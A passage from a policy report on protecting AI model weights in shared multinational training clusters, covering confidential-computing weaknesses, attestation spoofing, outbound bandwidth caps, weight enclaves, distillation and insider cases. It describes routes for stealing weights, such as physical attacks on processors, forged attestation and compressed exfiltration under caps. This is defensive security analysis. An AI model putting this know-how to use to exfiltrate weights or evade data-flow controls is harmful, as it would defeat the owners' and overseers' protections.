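That sum assumes that a result from one server holds for a whole cluster, which no published test appears to have shown. Asad and Grunseid measured one server, and Yin and Wang left the networks between servers for later work. At Glomfjord, 2,304 chips would fill 288 servers of eight, and a test on one server does not cover any of the traffic among them.

Traffic between servers is likely to be the problem. Large clusters move data directly between accelerators in different servers through the network cards, but Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this on the system they used. The data has to pass through the main processors at both ends instead, using the encrypted staging area. Yin and Wang measured transfers between the processor and a B300 accelerator at about a fifth of normal speed for a single process, and at 60 to 70 percent with many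 processes in parallel. How much this would slow a training run depends on how often the servers exchange data, and developers who train across many servers already try to limit these exchanges.

A newer standard, TDISP, would bring network cards and accelerators inside the protected area and make the detour unnecessary. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect Blackwell to support it with suitable processors and firmware, but in mid-2026 Asad and Grunseid could not yet use it. Nvidia says in *Confidential AI Solutions* that its next generation extends the protection to a whole rack at close to normal speed. The rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 accelerators. Even if this proves true, a cluster the size of Glomfjord's would need 32 racks, connected by ordinary networks.

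Attestation becomes harder at scale. NVIDIA warns that on Hopper chips, a routine repair that switches off faulty memory changes the accelerator's measurements, so older drivers report a failure even though nobody has tampered with anything. If, for illustration, each of 288 servers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a false alarm whenever a run started, the chance of at least one would be about 25 percent per start. Engineers who get used to overriding these alarms to get an expensive run going may override a real one. A tenant should therefore decide beforehand who may overrule a failed check, and should normally leave the suspect server out of the run until someone has explained the failure.

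The operator also runs the software that controls the switches, and the evidence a tenant receives does not cover that software or the routing tables. This matters when tenants share switches. On a B300 server, the operator can give different tenants sets of one, two, four or eight accelerators on the same switches, and Yin and Wang ran separate confidential tenants side by side in this way. Giving each tenant whole servers avoids most of this problem.

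### When the attacker can touch the machine

Chip makers promise strong protection against malicious software but much less against someone with access to the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the protection covers "basic physical attacks" but not "sophisticated physical attacks". Intel and AMD, whose processors protect the virtual machine, each define which attacks their own protections cover.

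In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere showed that someone with physical access to a server could break the protection on current Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. The attack also undermined attestation of Nvidia's accelerators, which relies on those processors. An operator could use it to show a tenant valid attestation evidence while running the tenant's work on unprotected machines. Shortly before, some of the same researchers and, separately, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had accessed protected data on older Intel hardware.

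Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the work did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). However, AMD did release updates from December 2025 onwards for a different flaw, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, that also requires physical access and falls outside its promises. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that the October findings call for a change to the processor itself, not just its firmware, so servers already in use will probably stay exposed until they are replaced.

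Vendors can reasonably exclude physical attacks from their promise when a tenant trusts the operator to guard the building and worries only about hackers. *AMD SEV-SNP* treats the findings as confirmation of that exclusion, because the attacks require specialised equipment and possession of the running machine. *TEE Anchor* adds that guarded data centres make such attacks harder. On a multinational cluster, however, the operator's technicians and the host state can be among the suspects, and they have the easiest access to the machines. The price of the equipment hardly matters to an intelligence service, and a host government can get the necessary time alone with a server more easily than anyone else.

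RAND's SL4 requires defending against OC4 attackers, who may break into a site as well as hack it. Confidential computing hardware therefore cannot bring a site to SL4 by itself if its makers exclude physical attack from their threat model. It gives substantial protection against network intruders, hostile tenants and administrators working through software. The tenant still depends on locks, cameras and escorts for protection against a technician who can open the machine.

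An attack demonstrated in 2026 is more troubling in one respect, because it needed no physical access. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers showed that a malicious cloud host could read and change the protected memory of virtual machines on AMD's server processors, and could forge the attestation reports tenants rely on. The technology is meant to protect tenants from a malicious host, so no vendor can call this attack out of scope.

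Tenants can't prevent such flaws, but they can use attestation to insist on repairs. AMD's notice on the firmware flaw lists a marker that shows whether a machine has received the update. A tenant can set its key module to refuse any machine without that marker, which is stronger than a contract deadline because the operator has to patch before the job can start.

Outsiders will probably find more flaws in Nvidia's confidential computing system, partly because few have been able to examine it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of the system, calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to figure out how it worked before they could test it, and they reported their findings to Nvidia.

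### Whose signature the tenant relies on

With attestation, a tenant no longer has to trust the operator with its data, but it relies heavily on the chip makers. *AMD SEV-SNP* states that the customer trusts AMD, its firmware and its signing keys, and nothing else in the cloud. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so on most clusters every signature in the chain leads back to a company under American law.

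This is an advantage for an American tenant in Abu Dhabi, because the company vouching for the machines is in the tenant's own country, and the host and its local partner, whom the tenant may worry about, have no say over the signature. ByteDance is in the opposite position at Glomfjord. If its strongest adversary is American intelligence, attestation would require it to trust companies that the American government can give orders to. A chip maker could in principle sign weakened firmware or vouch for an untrustworthy machine. There is no public evidence that any government has demanded this, and a company caught doing it would lose customers around the world. Still, a tenant that plans for state-level attackers cannot dismiss the possibility, and attestation would not reveal it because the signatures would be valid.

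A government could also act openly. If a tenant's key module requires a pass from Nvidia's attestation service and new sanctions forbid Nvidia to provide it, the module will not release the key. A job already running would continue, since Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. But hardware failures often interrupt jobs on large clusters, and the tenant could not restart an interrupted job. To guard against this, the tenant would need its own verifier with stored copies of the hardware makers' certificates and reference values, which would work only until the next firmware update.

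Ordinary attestation also does not show where a machine is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) identifies this limit in Nvidia's system, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) shows that a dishonest operator can produce valid evidence from hardware in a location of its choosing. A tenant that has agreed to train in Norway can verify from the signatures that its chips are genuine, but not that they are in Norway. This is a serious omission for a multinational cluster because location determines whose police can enter the building.

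### Asking more than one party

Several recent proposals add a second source of evidence to the chip maker's signature. *Proof of Cloud* would pair the usual report with one from a separate security chip on the server, which the cloud provider has signed, to show that the machine is in the provider's own data centre. *TEE Anchor* adds an endorsement from an organisation that takes responsibility for the machine. Both respond to physical attacks. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* instead tries to identify a particular card and its place on the network from its performance, without using the maker's key. It is meant for tenants who rent consumer cards and have no access to protected hardware, a setting quite different from a training cluster.

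With a second signature, a thief who has obtained a chip's attestation key must also deceive the endorser to pose as a genuine machine. On a shared cluster, however, the natural endorser is the operator, whom the tenant wanted to stop trusting. An independent endorser would be better, such as an inspection company or a panel with members from each tenant's country. It would record the servers' serial numbers, seal the racks and withdraw its endorsement if it found a broken seal. None of the three proposals goes this far; the panel extends them to a cluster with several owners.

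An endorser adds a new fact, such as the server's location, while a verifier only checks existing evidence. If three tenants' governments each run a verifier on the same report from Nvidia, one dishonest verifier cannot fool them all, but all three will accept a false report that carries a valid signature. Adding verifiers therefore does not protect tenants against the chip maker.

More parties also mean more ways for the process to stall. If a key module consults three verifiers that each answer 99 percent of the time, and all three must approve, it can release a key only about 97 percent of the time, and each of the three can block a rival's run. If two approvals are enough, the figure rises to 99.97 percent and no single party has a veto. The two-out-of-three rule works for verifiers because they all check the same thing, but it doesn't work for endorsers, who vouch for different things.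 A confirmed location cannot make up for a chip that failed its check.

Only a chip from another maker would give the tenant a second, independent root of trust. Current servers already combine two roots, since the main processor and the accelerator usually come from different companies, but both companies are normally American. A Chinese tenant might prefer a Chinese accelerator, which American tenants would have the same reason to distrust. Tenants from rival countries could therefore each choose a root they accept only if they have separate hardware. Allied tenants are more likely to accept a shared root.

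### What the SL5 Standard asks buyers to demand

Many of these limits are built into the chips, so a buyer who wants better protection has to ask for it before the maker finishes the design. Thiergart and colleagues list six features that contracts should require for accelerators in weight enclaves, the isolated parts of a network where weights may be used unencrypted. The last column compares each feature with the published descriptions of Blackwell. The standard makes only part of this comparison.

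| Feature | What the buyer should demand | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | An identity key built in at manufacture, and storage for keys that the server cannot access | Nvidia fuses a signing key into each chip |
| Memory isolation | The accelerator blocks the server's access to its memory, and the server cannot override this | Depends on the main processor's protected mode |
| Encrypted links | Hardware encryption of all data between accelerators | Covers up to eight accelerators |
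| Execution integrity | A verified start-up, firmware signed by the manufacturer, and signatures on all code that runs | Firmware has to be signed; verification of other code depends on the main processor |
| Attestation | Proof of identity and configuration that does not rely on the server; accelerators also authenticate each other | Signed reports, which the tenant needs to combine with the main processor's evidence |
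| Tamper protection | Detection of tampering wherever data is unencrypted, and possibly automatic erasure | Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks |

Memory isolation is the most important gap. Because Blackwell relies on the main processor, a flaw in Intel's or AMD's protection can expose the accelerator too, as the October 2025 findings showed. An accelerator that protected its own memory would remove the main processor from the chain of trust. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does this. It was built around accelerators from Huawei, a Chinese company, so the idea is not tied to one country's chips.

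Another concern is that a compromised server could leak data by combining operations that are harmless and approved individually. Current products have no defence against this. One remedy is for the accelerator's firmware to accept operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC. Another is to allow only larger, ready-made blocks of operations, each checked as a whole. The second remedy does not need the chip maker's help, but it makes work harder for the tenant's engineers, who change their training code often.

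The standard also goes beyond Nvidia's usual practice by asking for continuous attestation with logs that reveal tampering. A check at start-up provides little assurance about a machine two months into a run. On current hardware, a tenant could come closer to continuous attestation by requesting fresh evidence whenever the cluster loads a checkpoint and at fixed intervals in between.

Before accepting a delivery, buyers should test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the server cannot read protected memory, that the attestation is valid, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Sampling is a good way to find a design that does not work as advertised, since every chip would share the fault, but it would probably miss a few altered chips among thousands.

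Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether accelerators with all these features will be available by their target of 2028 or 2029. Security features take years to develop, and a buyer has no influence once the design is fixed. In a shared cluster, the operator usually buys the hardware, but the tenants bear the risk. An operator the size of Nscale has little leverage over Nvidia, and a tenant that rents 2,304 chips for a few years has less. The largest AI developers and the governments that finance public supercomputers are better placed to demand these features, and smaller tenants would benefit if chipmakers built them into every chip they sell.

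## Limiting what can leave the cluster

An outbound limit caps how much data can leave a protected area in a given time. It restricts how much of the weights an intruder can steal if access controls, tenant isolation and confidential computing fail unnoticed. The cap should preferably be enforced in hardware, so that an intruder who controls the software cannot raise it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack.

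The limit is useful because weights are very large, while most of what a cluster has to send out, such as text answers and measurements, is small. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, the size of weights makes them easier to defend than ideas, since nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation. An outbound limit therefore does little to protect research know-how, or code, which is small enough to fit under most caps.

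### Size divided by speed

The time it takes to copy a file is its size divided by the speed of the link. The two-terabyte weight file of a trillion-weight model contains 16 trillion bits, at eight bits to a byte. Copying it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second.

| Speed of the link | Weight file, 2 terabytes | Full checkpoint, 12 terabytes |
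|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | Under 3 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 111 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | About 3 years |

An owner can also set the cap by deciding how long a theft should take. If stealing a two-terabyte model file should take at least two years, by which time the model will have lost much of its value, the cap comes to about 250 kilobits per second. Language models produce text in tokens, pieces of words that take up roughly four bytes each, so this cap allows about 8,000 tokens per second. That would serve 160 people at once at 50 tokens per second each.

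That is enough for a research team but not for a public service. A million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and a link of that speed could carry the weight file in under three hours. Customers would almost certainly notice if an intruder took over the whole link, because their answers would stop. But the protection would then depend on someone noticing, and a hard cap is supposed to work even if nobody does.

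*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) raises the objection that a thief may not need the file at full size. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* partly answers this by pointing out that text generally compresses better than weights, so a defender who compresses legitimate answers can set a lower cap. Neither point settles the matter, so an owner should leave a wide margin and review the cap as the research develops.

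### Weight enclaves

The SL5 Standard relies heavily on limits on what can leave. Thiergart and colleagues start with an organisation-wide network that has no connection to any outside network. Inside it, weight enclaves hold the systems that need direct access to the weights, including those for training, adapting and running the model.

An enclave runs only software that the organisation has tested, signed and put on an approved list. Engineers may not develop code interactively there, although they may in the wider network, where the organisation also runs experiments that its AI models design. This severely restricts engineers who are used to fixing a training run while it is going.

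Hardware enforces the cap at the boundary between the enclave and the wider network. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to work within it. The organisation can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. It can also shorten what comes out, for example by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning or combining many results into one. Or the strongest model can send out only a plan for an experiment, for weaker models outside to carry out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a similar method for answering users, in which the strongest model gives only very short answers to questions from a weaker one, which writes the full reply.

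Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Anything too large for the cap travels on encrypted physical media, in practice a hand-carried drive. These drives bypass the cap by design, and a courier who delivers one two-terabyte drive a day moves as much data as a link running at 185 megabits per second. The security of the drives depends on the encryption, who holds the key and who handles them.

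Thiergart and colleagues say that capping outbound data works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and that the organisation needs other controls if it is not. They have not yet settled on values for the cap, which depend on the model's size and on the attacker.

A cap also has to cover every way out of the cluster. IAPS distinguishes the main networks, the management networks and covert channels. On a shared cluster the management network is the easiest to forget, because it belongs to the operator, whose engineers may connect to it from another country. If a tenant caps its own internet link but the operator's management link has no cap, the tenant is not protected against intruders who use the management link.

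The NIST control that the standard builds on calls for regular tests of whether data can get out, and a tenant could ask to take part in them. The simplest test would be to send a dummy file out of the enclave and time the transfer. This would show whether the cap on that route is enforced, without relying on the operator's description, but it would not test any other route.

### RAND's secure inference centre

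RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that only run finished models. The design strictly divides the system into parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. In a common type of diode, one side has a light source and the other a light sensor, so no software setting can make data flow backwards.

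An inference centre needs an outbound path to send answers. One-way links can separate this path from the one that brings in questions, leaving designers a single exit to guard. For the most important parts, RAND recommends formal methods, meaning mathematical proof that a component meets its specification. Proof is practical only for small, simple components, which is one reason the design includes as few features as possible.

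RAND says the centres would be less flexible because of limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use, and says they can be built now with proven technology. This is compatible with Nevo's doubts about existing facilities, because RAND's centre is still only a design and its restrictions would prevent full use of the model.

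The design suits a finished model in a foreign country better than it suits a training cluster. Weights loaded into an inference centre never need to come out, whereas a training cluster takes in data and must deliver the weights the customer has paid for. The design also relies on fixed software, which is an obstacle for training because developers change their code often.

### What AI companies have deployed

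Anthropic has published the most about its own use of outbound limits. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it introduced more than 100 security controls, most of them established practice elsewhere. *Activating ASL3 protections* identifies one as more specific to protecting weights, "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights. The company's security systems can block unusual outgoing traffic. Anthropic expected to eventually make the limits so low that a thief would have great difficulty finishing the theft before being detected. It had to map how data left its systems before it could limit the flow, and the mapping also helped it detect other problems.

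This measure is weaker than the cap in the SL5 Standard because it still relies partly on detection. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites Anthropic's limits as an example of a strong guarantee against theft, but that overstates what the company claimed. In its accompanying report, Anthropic calls the controls experimental and describes them as a step towards isolated networks, which might eventually be necessary.

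Progress towards isolation has been uneven. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that in May 2026 the company doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By 19 October it had built prototype environments and run work in them to measure how much they would reduce productivity, but it had not given them matching physical protection. Like RAND, Anthropic is starting with inference, which it planned to move into isolated environments in the near future. The plan did not include training.

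The company has also built a prototype that checks whether the answers leaving its systems come from a particular set of weights. Such checks complement a cap, which limits how much data leaves but not what it contains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends using both, along with a rule that every message leaving an inference server must match an incoming request.

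It is less clear whether these measures apply when a model is hosted at another organization's site. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls. It lists several, including separation of systems, logging and protection against insiders, but not outbound limits, though it does not present the list as complete. OpenAI, which will help operate the Abu Dhabi cluster, has published security principles for sites in partner countries. In them it promises hardware-backed security, zero trust and control over who gets access, but does not mention a cap on outgoing data. The principles do include a review before each new model goes to such a site. OpenAI also accepts that some models may be too risky for some places, and if it keeps a model's weights away from a site, it does not need outbound limits there to protect them.

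### When the weights are the product

Several kinds of legitimate traffic on a shared training cluster are far too large to fit under a cap on outbound data that would protect the weights. Public documents give no measurements of this traffic, so the table uses invented but plausible figures for a trillion-weight model.

| Traffic | Assumption | Average speed it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text for a research team | 160 people at 50 tokens per second | 0.25 megabits per second |
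| Finished weights to the tenant's home | 2 terabytes within a day | 185 megabits per second |
| Backup at another site | One 12-terabyte checkpoint a day | 1.1 gigabits per second |
| Checkpoints to storage | 12 terabytes every hour | 27 gigabits per second |
| Training across two sites | 2 terabytes each way every 10 seconds | 1.6 terabits per second each way |

Only the output in the first row fits under the caps discussed above. The others are the model itself or something of the same size, so they do not meet the SL5 Standard's condition that outputs be much smaller than the model.

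Checkpoints are the easiest to deal with, because the hourly copies never cross the enclave's boundary if the storage is inside it. On many shared clusters, though, all tenants use the same storage system, so every checkpoint would leave the enclave. A tenant that wants an enclave therefore needs its own storage, which isolation from other tenants also requires. Backups at another site would have to be less frequent and be carried on physical drives.

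A cap on outbound data is harder to reconcile with exporting the finished weights, because it slows the owner's copy as much as a thief's. The documents allow an exception for approved bulk transfers. Under the standard, two authorised people would approve the release, then the tenant would load the weights onto an encrypted drive for a courier to carry out. The inconvenience is small compared with the cost of a run lasting several months, since the weights leave only once, at the end.

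Moving the data on a drive is slower than briefly lifting the cap, but it leaves the cap in place. With the cap lifted, the transfer would take under three minutes at 100 gigabits per second. However, a cap that can be lifted is only as strong as the procedure for lifting it, and on a shared cluster that procedure usually belongs to the operator's management layer, which an intruder may already control. If the parties insist on using the network, lifting the cap should at least require a physical switch that takes one person from the tenant and one from the operator to use.

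The operator cannot tell by itself whether a large transfer is legitimate. Tenants normally encrypt what they send, so an approved copy of the weights looks the same from outside as a stolen one. The tenant that owns the model therefore has to approve the transfer. Where several parties own a model, as in Belfield's allied partnership, its release could require approval from people in two member countries instead of two colleagues. This would extend the standard, which Thiergart and colleagues wrote for one organisation.

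A single cap for a whole site would also work badly. It has to be high enough for all the tenants together, and an intruder in one tenant's area might be able to use the others' share. If five tenants each need 1 megabit per second and share a cap of 5, stealing two terabytes could take 37 days instead of 185. A site-wide cap also doesn't stop one tenant from taking another's weights, because that transfer stays inside the site. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* recommends limiting transfers between parts of a system as well as at its edge, and on a shared cluster the natural place for the internal limits is the boundary between tenants.

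These problems suggest giving each tenant that needs one a separate enclave, with its own cap, storage and list of approved software. The standard allows an organisation to have several enclaves, but using them to separate rival tenants would be new. Separate enclaves would also let a site serve different kinds of user. For example, a public supercomputer whose scientists may need to send home terabytes of results could reserve a few hundred servers as an enclave for one valuable run and leave the rest uncapped.

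Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. If a future version requires a separate building, neither colocation sites nor most shared clusters could hold the enclaves of two rival companies. If separate racks are enough, existing sites could probably adapt.

Each tenant would have to approve and sign its own training code, because it will not want the operator or another tenant's home government to read it. Signing keeps out an intruder's code but does not protect the operator from a hostile tenant. The cap on outbound data therefore helps the operator too, because it applies no matter whose software is running.

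Isolation from outside networks is probably the hardest requirement to accept for a multinational cluster. Users of a shared cluster normally log in over the internet from their own countries. Under the standard, they could work only from offices that belong to the protected network and meet the same building rules as the cluster. That would be expensive for a company with one office abroad and infeasible for the thousands of people who use a public supercomputer.

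### Training across several sites

Some developers would like to train one model across several sites because a single site may not get enough electricity. A multinational project also has a political reason to do this, since each country might want some of the hardware on its own soil. The sites would have to exchange gradients, and the simplest method does this at every training step.

A model's gradients contain one number for every weight, so at the same precision a full set of gradients is the same size as the weights. Any bandwidth cap that lets a link send the gradients therefore also lets it send the weights in the same time, because a cap limits only the amount of data sent.

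A bandwidth limit strict enough to deter distributed training may be far too loose to slow the theft of model weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limiting the links between small groups of chips so that nobody can secretly combine them for a large training run. It suggests that a limit might be sufficient if sending the gradients took ten hours, which for a two-terabyte file corresponds to about 440 megabits per second. At that speed, a thief could copy two terabytes of weights in the same ten hours. Making the theft take 185 days would require a cap more than 400 times lower.

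Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site train alone for longer between exchanges. If the sites in the table exchanged gradients every 500 steps instead of at every step, average traffic would fall from 1.6 terabits per second to 3.2 gigabits per second. The links would then be affordable, but a 3.2-gigabit link could still carry the weights in under an hour and a half.

Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rules may make training across sites infeasible. As a speculative alternative, they mention reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, with the sites exchanging gradients once a day on physical media. Reinforcement learning is a plausible candidate because much of the work is generating attempts, which each site can do separately. But the sites would synchronise only 90 times in a 90-day run, and the couriers would have to arrive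 on time every day, which is harder between Abu Dhabi and the United States than between two towns in one country.

They also ask whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough. The standard permits such links between offices and other parts of the wider network if each has two encryption devices from different suppliers in series, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. It is an open question whether that would stop a state, and the answer could change the rule for enclaves. The devices protect data on the cable between two sites, but not against an intruder at either end, which is the threat the cap is meant to address. If the rule changed to allow these links, the weights would be only as safe as the weaker of the two sites, and each host state could reach the whole model.

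For now, the partners could more realistically divide the work so that the weights seldom have to move. One country could host a complete training run and another the service that answers queries, with the finished model carried between them on a drive. Brookings frames the policy question similarly, asking which assets and workloads can be in which country and on what conditions. With this division, the partners could not pool chips across borders for a single run, and they would have to agree on who hosts the training.

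### Copying a model through its answers

A cap on outgoing data does not prevent distillation, because a rival trains on the answers that the owner sells, which pass through the cap legitimately.

In a joint advisory issued in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI state that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from American models, in millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and consider it likely that the Chinese government knew. They also say that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training a model is misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained this way.

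The companies whose models were copied had already made similar accusations. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described one campaign of 100,000 queries. These accusations come from competitors and from a government in a technological contest with China. The agencies' advisory specifies which models each company used and when, but "core" is a judgement about strategy that outsiders cannot easily check.

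Ten billion tokens take up about 40 gigabytes, a fiftieth of the two-terabyte weight file, and could leave the cluster in less than four days under a cap of 1 megabit per second. A cap low enough to prevent this would leave the owner with almost nothing to sell.

The agencies instead recommend measures that apply to the service and its customers. They want AI companies to detect suspicious accounts and patterns of use, to subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, and to share information with each other and with cloud providers, since the campaigns spread their requests over many channels. The risk of altering answers is that a company may suspect the wrong customer and give worse answers to someone who paid for good ones.

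Outbound limits help a little, indirectly, against distillation. The agencies report that distillers try to obtain the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting this reasoning before answers leave an enclave.

A thief who copies a model's weights has the model itself, not the imitation that distillation produces. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models may not last as companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation. Even if he is right, an imitator that loses access to a model keeps what it has already learned from it.

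The risk of distillation on a shared cluster depends on what the site does. A tenant that only trains models there exposes few answers to outsiders. If the site mainly answers queries, as Stargate UAE probably will, a strict cap on outgoing data would be impractical and distillation would always be possible. A neighbouring tenant could attempt it by becoming a customer.

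## Insiders and staff vetting across borders

Even with bandwidth caps and locked racks, a shared cluster needs people to replace failed servers, carry the encrypted drives and approve the release of finished weights. These people work for different employers and are citizens of different countries. An insider is anyone with legitimate access who misuses it, or who is pressured or tricked into misusing it.

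Hiring checks do little against employees who join honestly and change sides later, whether for money, out of conviction or under threat, because there is nothing to find when they are hired. The checks matter far more against a planted hire, who applies for the job on an intelligence service's behalf. North Korea, for example, has placed IT workers in remote jobs at Western companies under false identities, mostly to earn money for the state. Contractors work on the site for other firms, such as chip suppliers or cooling companies, and the site's managers may never have seen how those firms check their staff. Tenants may likewise never have seen how the operator checks its own staff.

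Guo and Tomlinson count unintentional exposure as an insider threat, alongside theft and sabotage. One example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is an engineer who reveals too much in a conference talk.

### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, committed the best-documented insider theft of AI secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than two thousand pages of confidential documents between about May 2022 and April 2023. They described Google's own AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one training machine. While still working for Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company around June 2022, and by early 2023 he was running his own company. He told potential investors that he could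 build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Ding took know-how rather than model weights. Two thousand pages of plain text come to roughly 6 megabytes, which would take less than a minute to send under a cap of 1 megabit per second, so an outbound limit would not have stopped him.

In January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage verdicts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized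 and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*) but let the trade-secret verdicts stand.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The sentencing guidelines suggested no more than six months, which the judge considered too little (Rosen, 2026, *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*). The legal maximum was ten years per count. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

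The Ding case is strong evidence that one engineer can take a company's designs over many months, but only weak evidence about state operations. Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China catch up in computing infrastructure, so a state could have gained from a theft it never ordered. On RAND's scale he was an ordinary OC3 insider. A trained agent backed by an intelligence service would presumably have been more careful.

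### Other prosecutions

Sentences in other insider cases have been longer. The U.S. Attorney's Office in Los Angeles announced a 46-month prison sentence for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, a developer of missile-detection technology for the US government. Peter Williams, a former executive of the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of trade-secret theft, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026). Seniority doesn't guarantee loyalty, so an executive who doesn't need access to weights shouldn't have it.

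Prosecutors also pursue insider sabotage. The U.S. Attorney's Office in San Francisco (2023) announced a 24-month sentence for Miklos Daniel Brody, a disgruntled cloud engineer who had intentionally damaged a protected computer and lied to a government agency. An angry administrator with similar access to a shared cluster could stop several tenants' training runs at once, with no foreign government involved.

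All four cases are American and ended in a conviction or a guilty plea. They leave out insiders who went undetected or whose employers quietly dismissed them, so they are a poor basis for estimating how common insiders are.

### Engineers in China on the Pentagon's cloud

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the US Defense Department's computer systems. Only US citizens with security clearances may access the department's most sensitive data, so Microsoft assigned Americans with clearances, known as digital escorts, to supervise the foreign engineers. The escorts often lacked the technical skill to judge what the engineers were doing, and some were former military personnel with little coding experience.

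The arrangement was critical to Microsoft's success in winning the government's cloud business, and ProPublica found that Pentagon officials failed to notice it under three presidents. Microsoft repeatedly said it had disclosed the practice, but the security plan ProPublica obtained mentions neither its operations in China nor foreign engineers. Microsoft also used escorts in a cloud service for other agencies, whose users included the Justice Department's antitrust division. ProPublica reported a security risk but did not identify any theft.

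Microsoft announced within weeks that it had stopped using China-based engineers on the Defense Department's systems, but declined to comment on the omissions in its security plan. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access those systems, ProPublica reported. The rules the department issued in September 2025 are narrower. According to ProPublica, they ban China-based personnel and require companies to keep records of maintenance by their foreign engineers. This implies that engineers in other countries may continue to work on the systems.

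A clearance is evidence of an escort's loyalty, but the escort may still not understand an expert's commands. Shared clusters have the same problem because specialists from chip makers and software suppliers repair equipment, on site or remotely, that the operator's own staff may not fully understand. Tenants could require escorts who can do the job unaided, or require the specialist to write the instructions in advance for a qualified member of the operator's staff to check and run. They should also ask the operator which countries its remote engineers work from, since the Pentagon apparently did not find this out for years.

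### The SL5 personnel scheme

The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) offers the most detailed public proposal for vetting staff at an AI company. It would have the company assign each position a sensitivity level from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 covers ordinary company access, and SenL-5 covers custodians of the model weights. These levels are separate from SL1 to SL5, which rate the protection of a whole system.

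| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Background disclosure form; rescreening every 18 months; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | As for SenL-1, with more frequent rescreening | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Adds reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and with references | Adds notice of travel and acceptance of the two-approval rule |
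| SenL-5 | The same interviews; rescreening every 13 months; intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Adds rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving the job |

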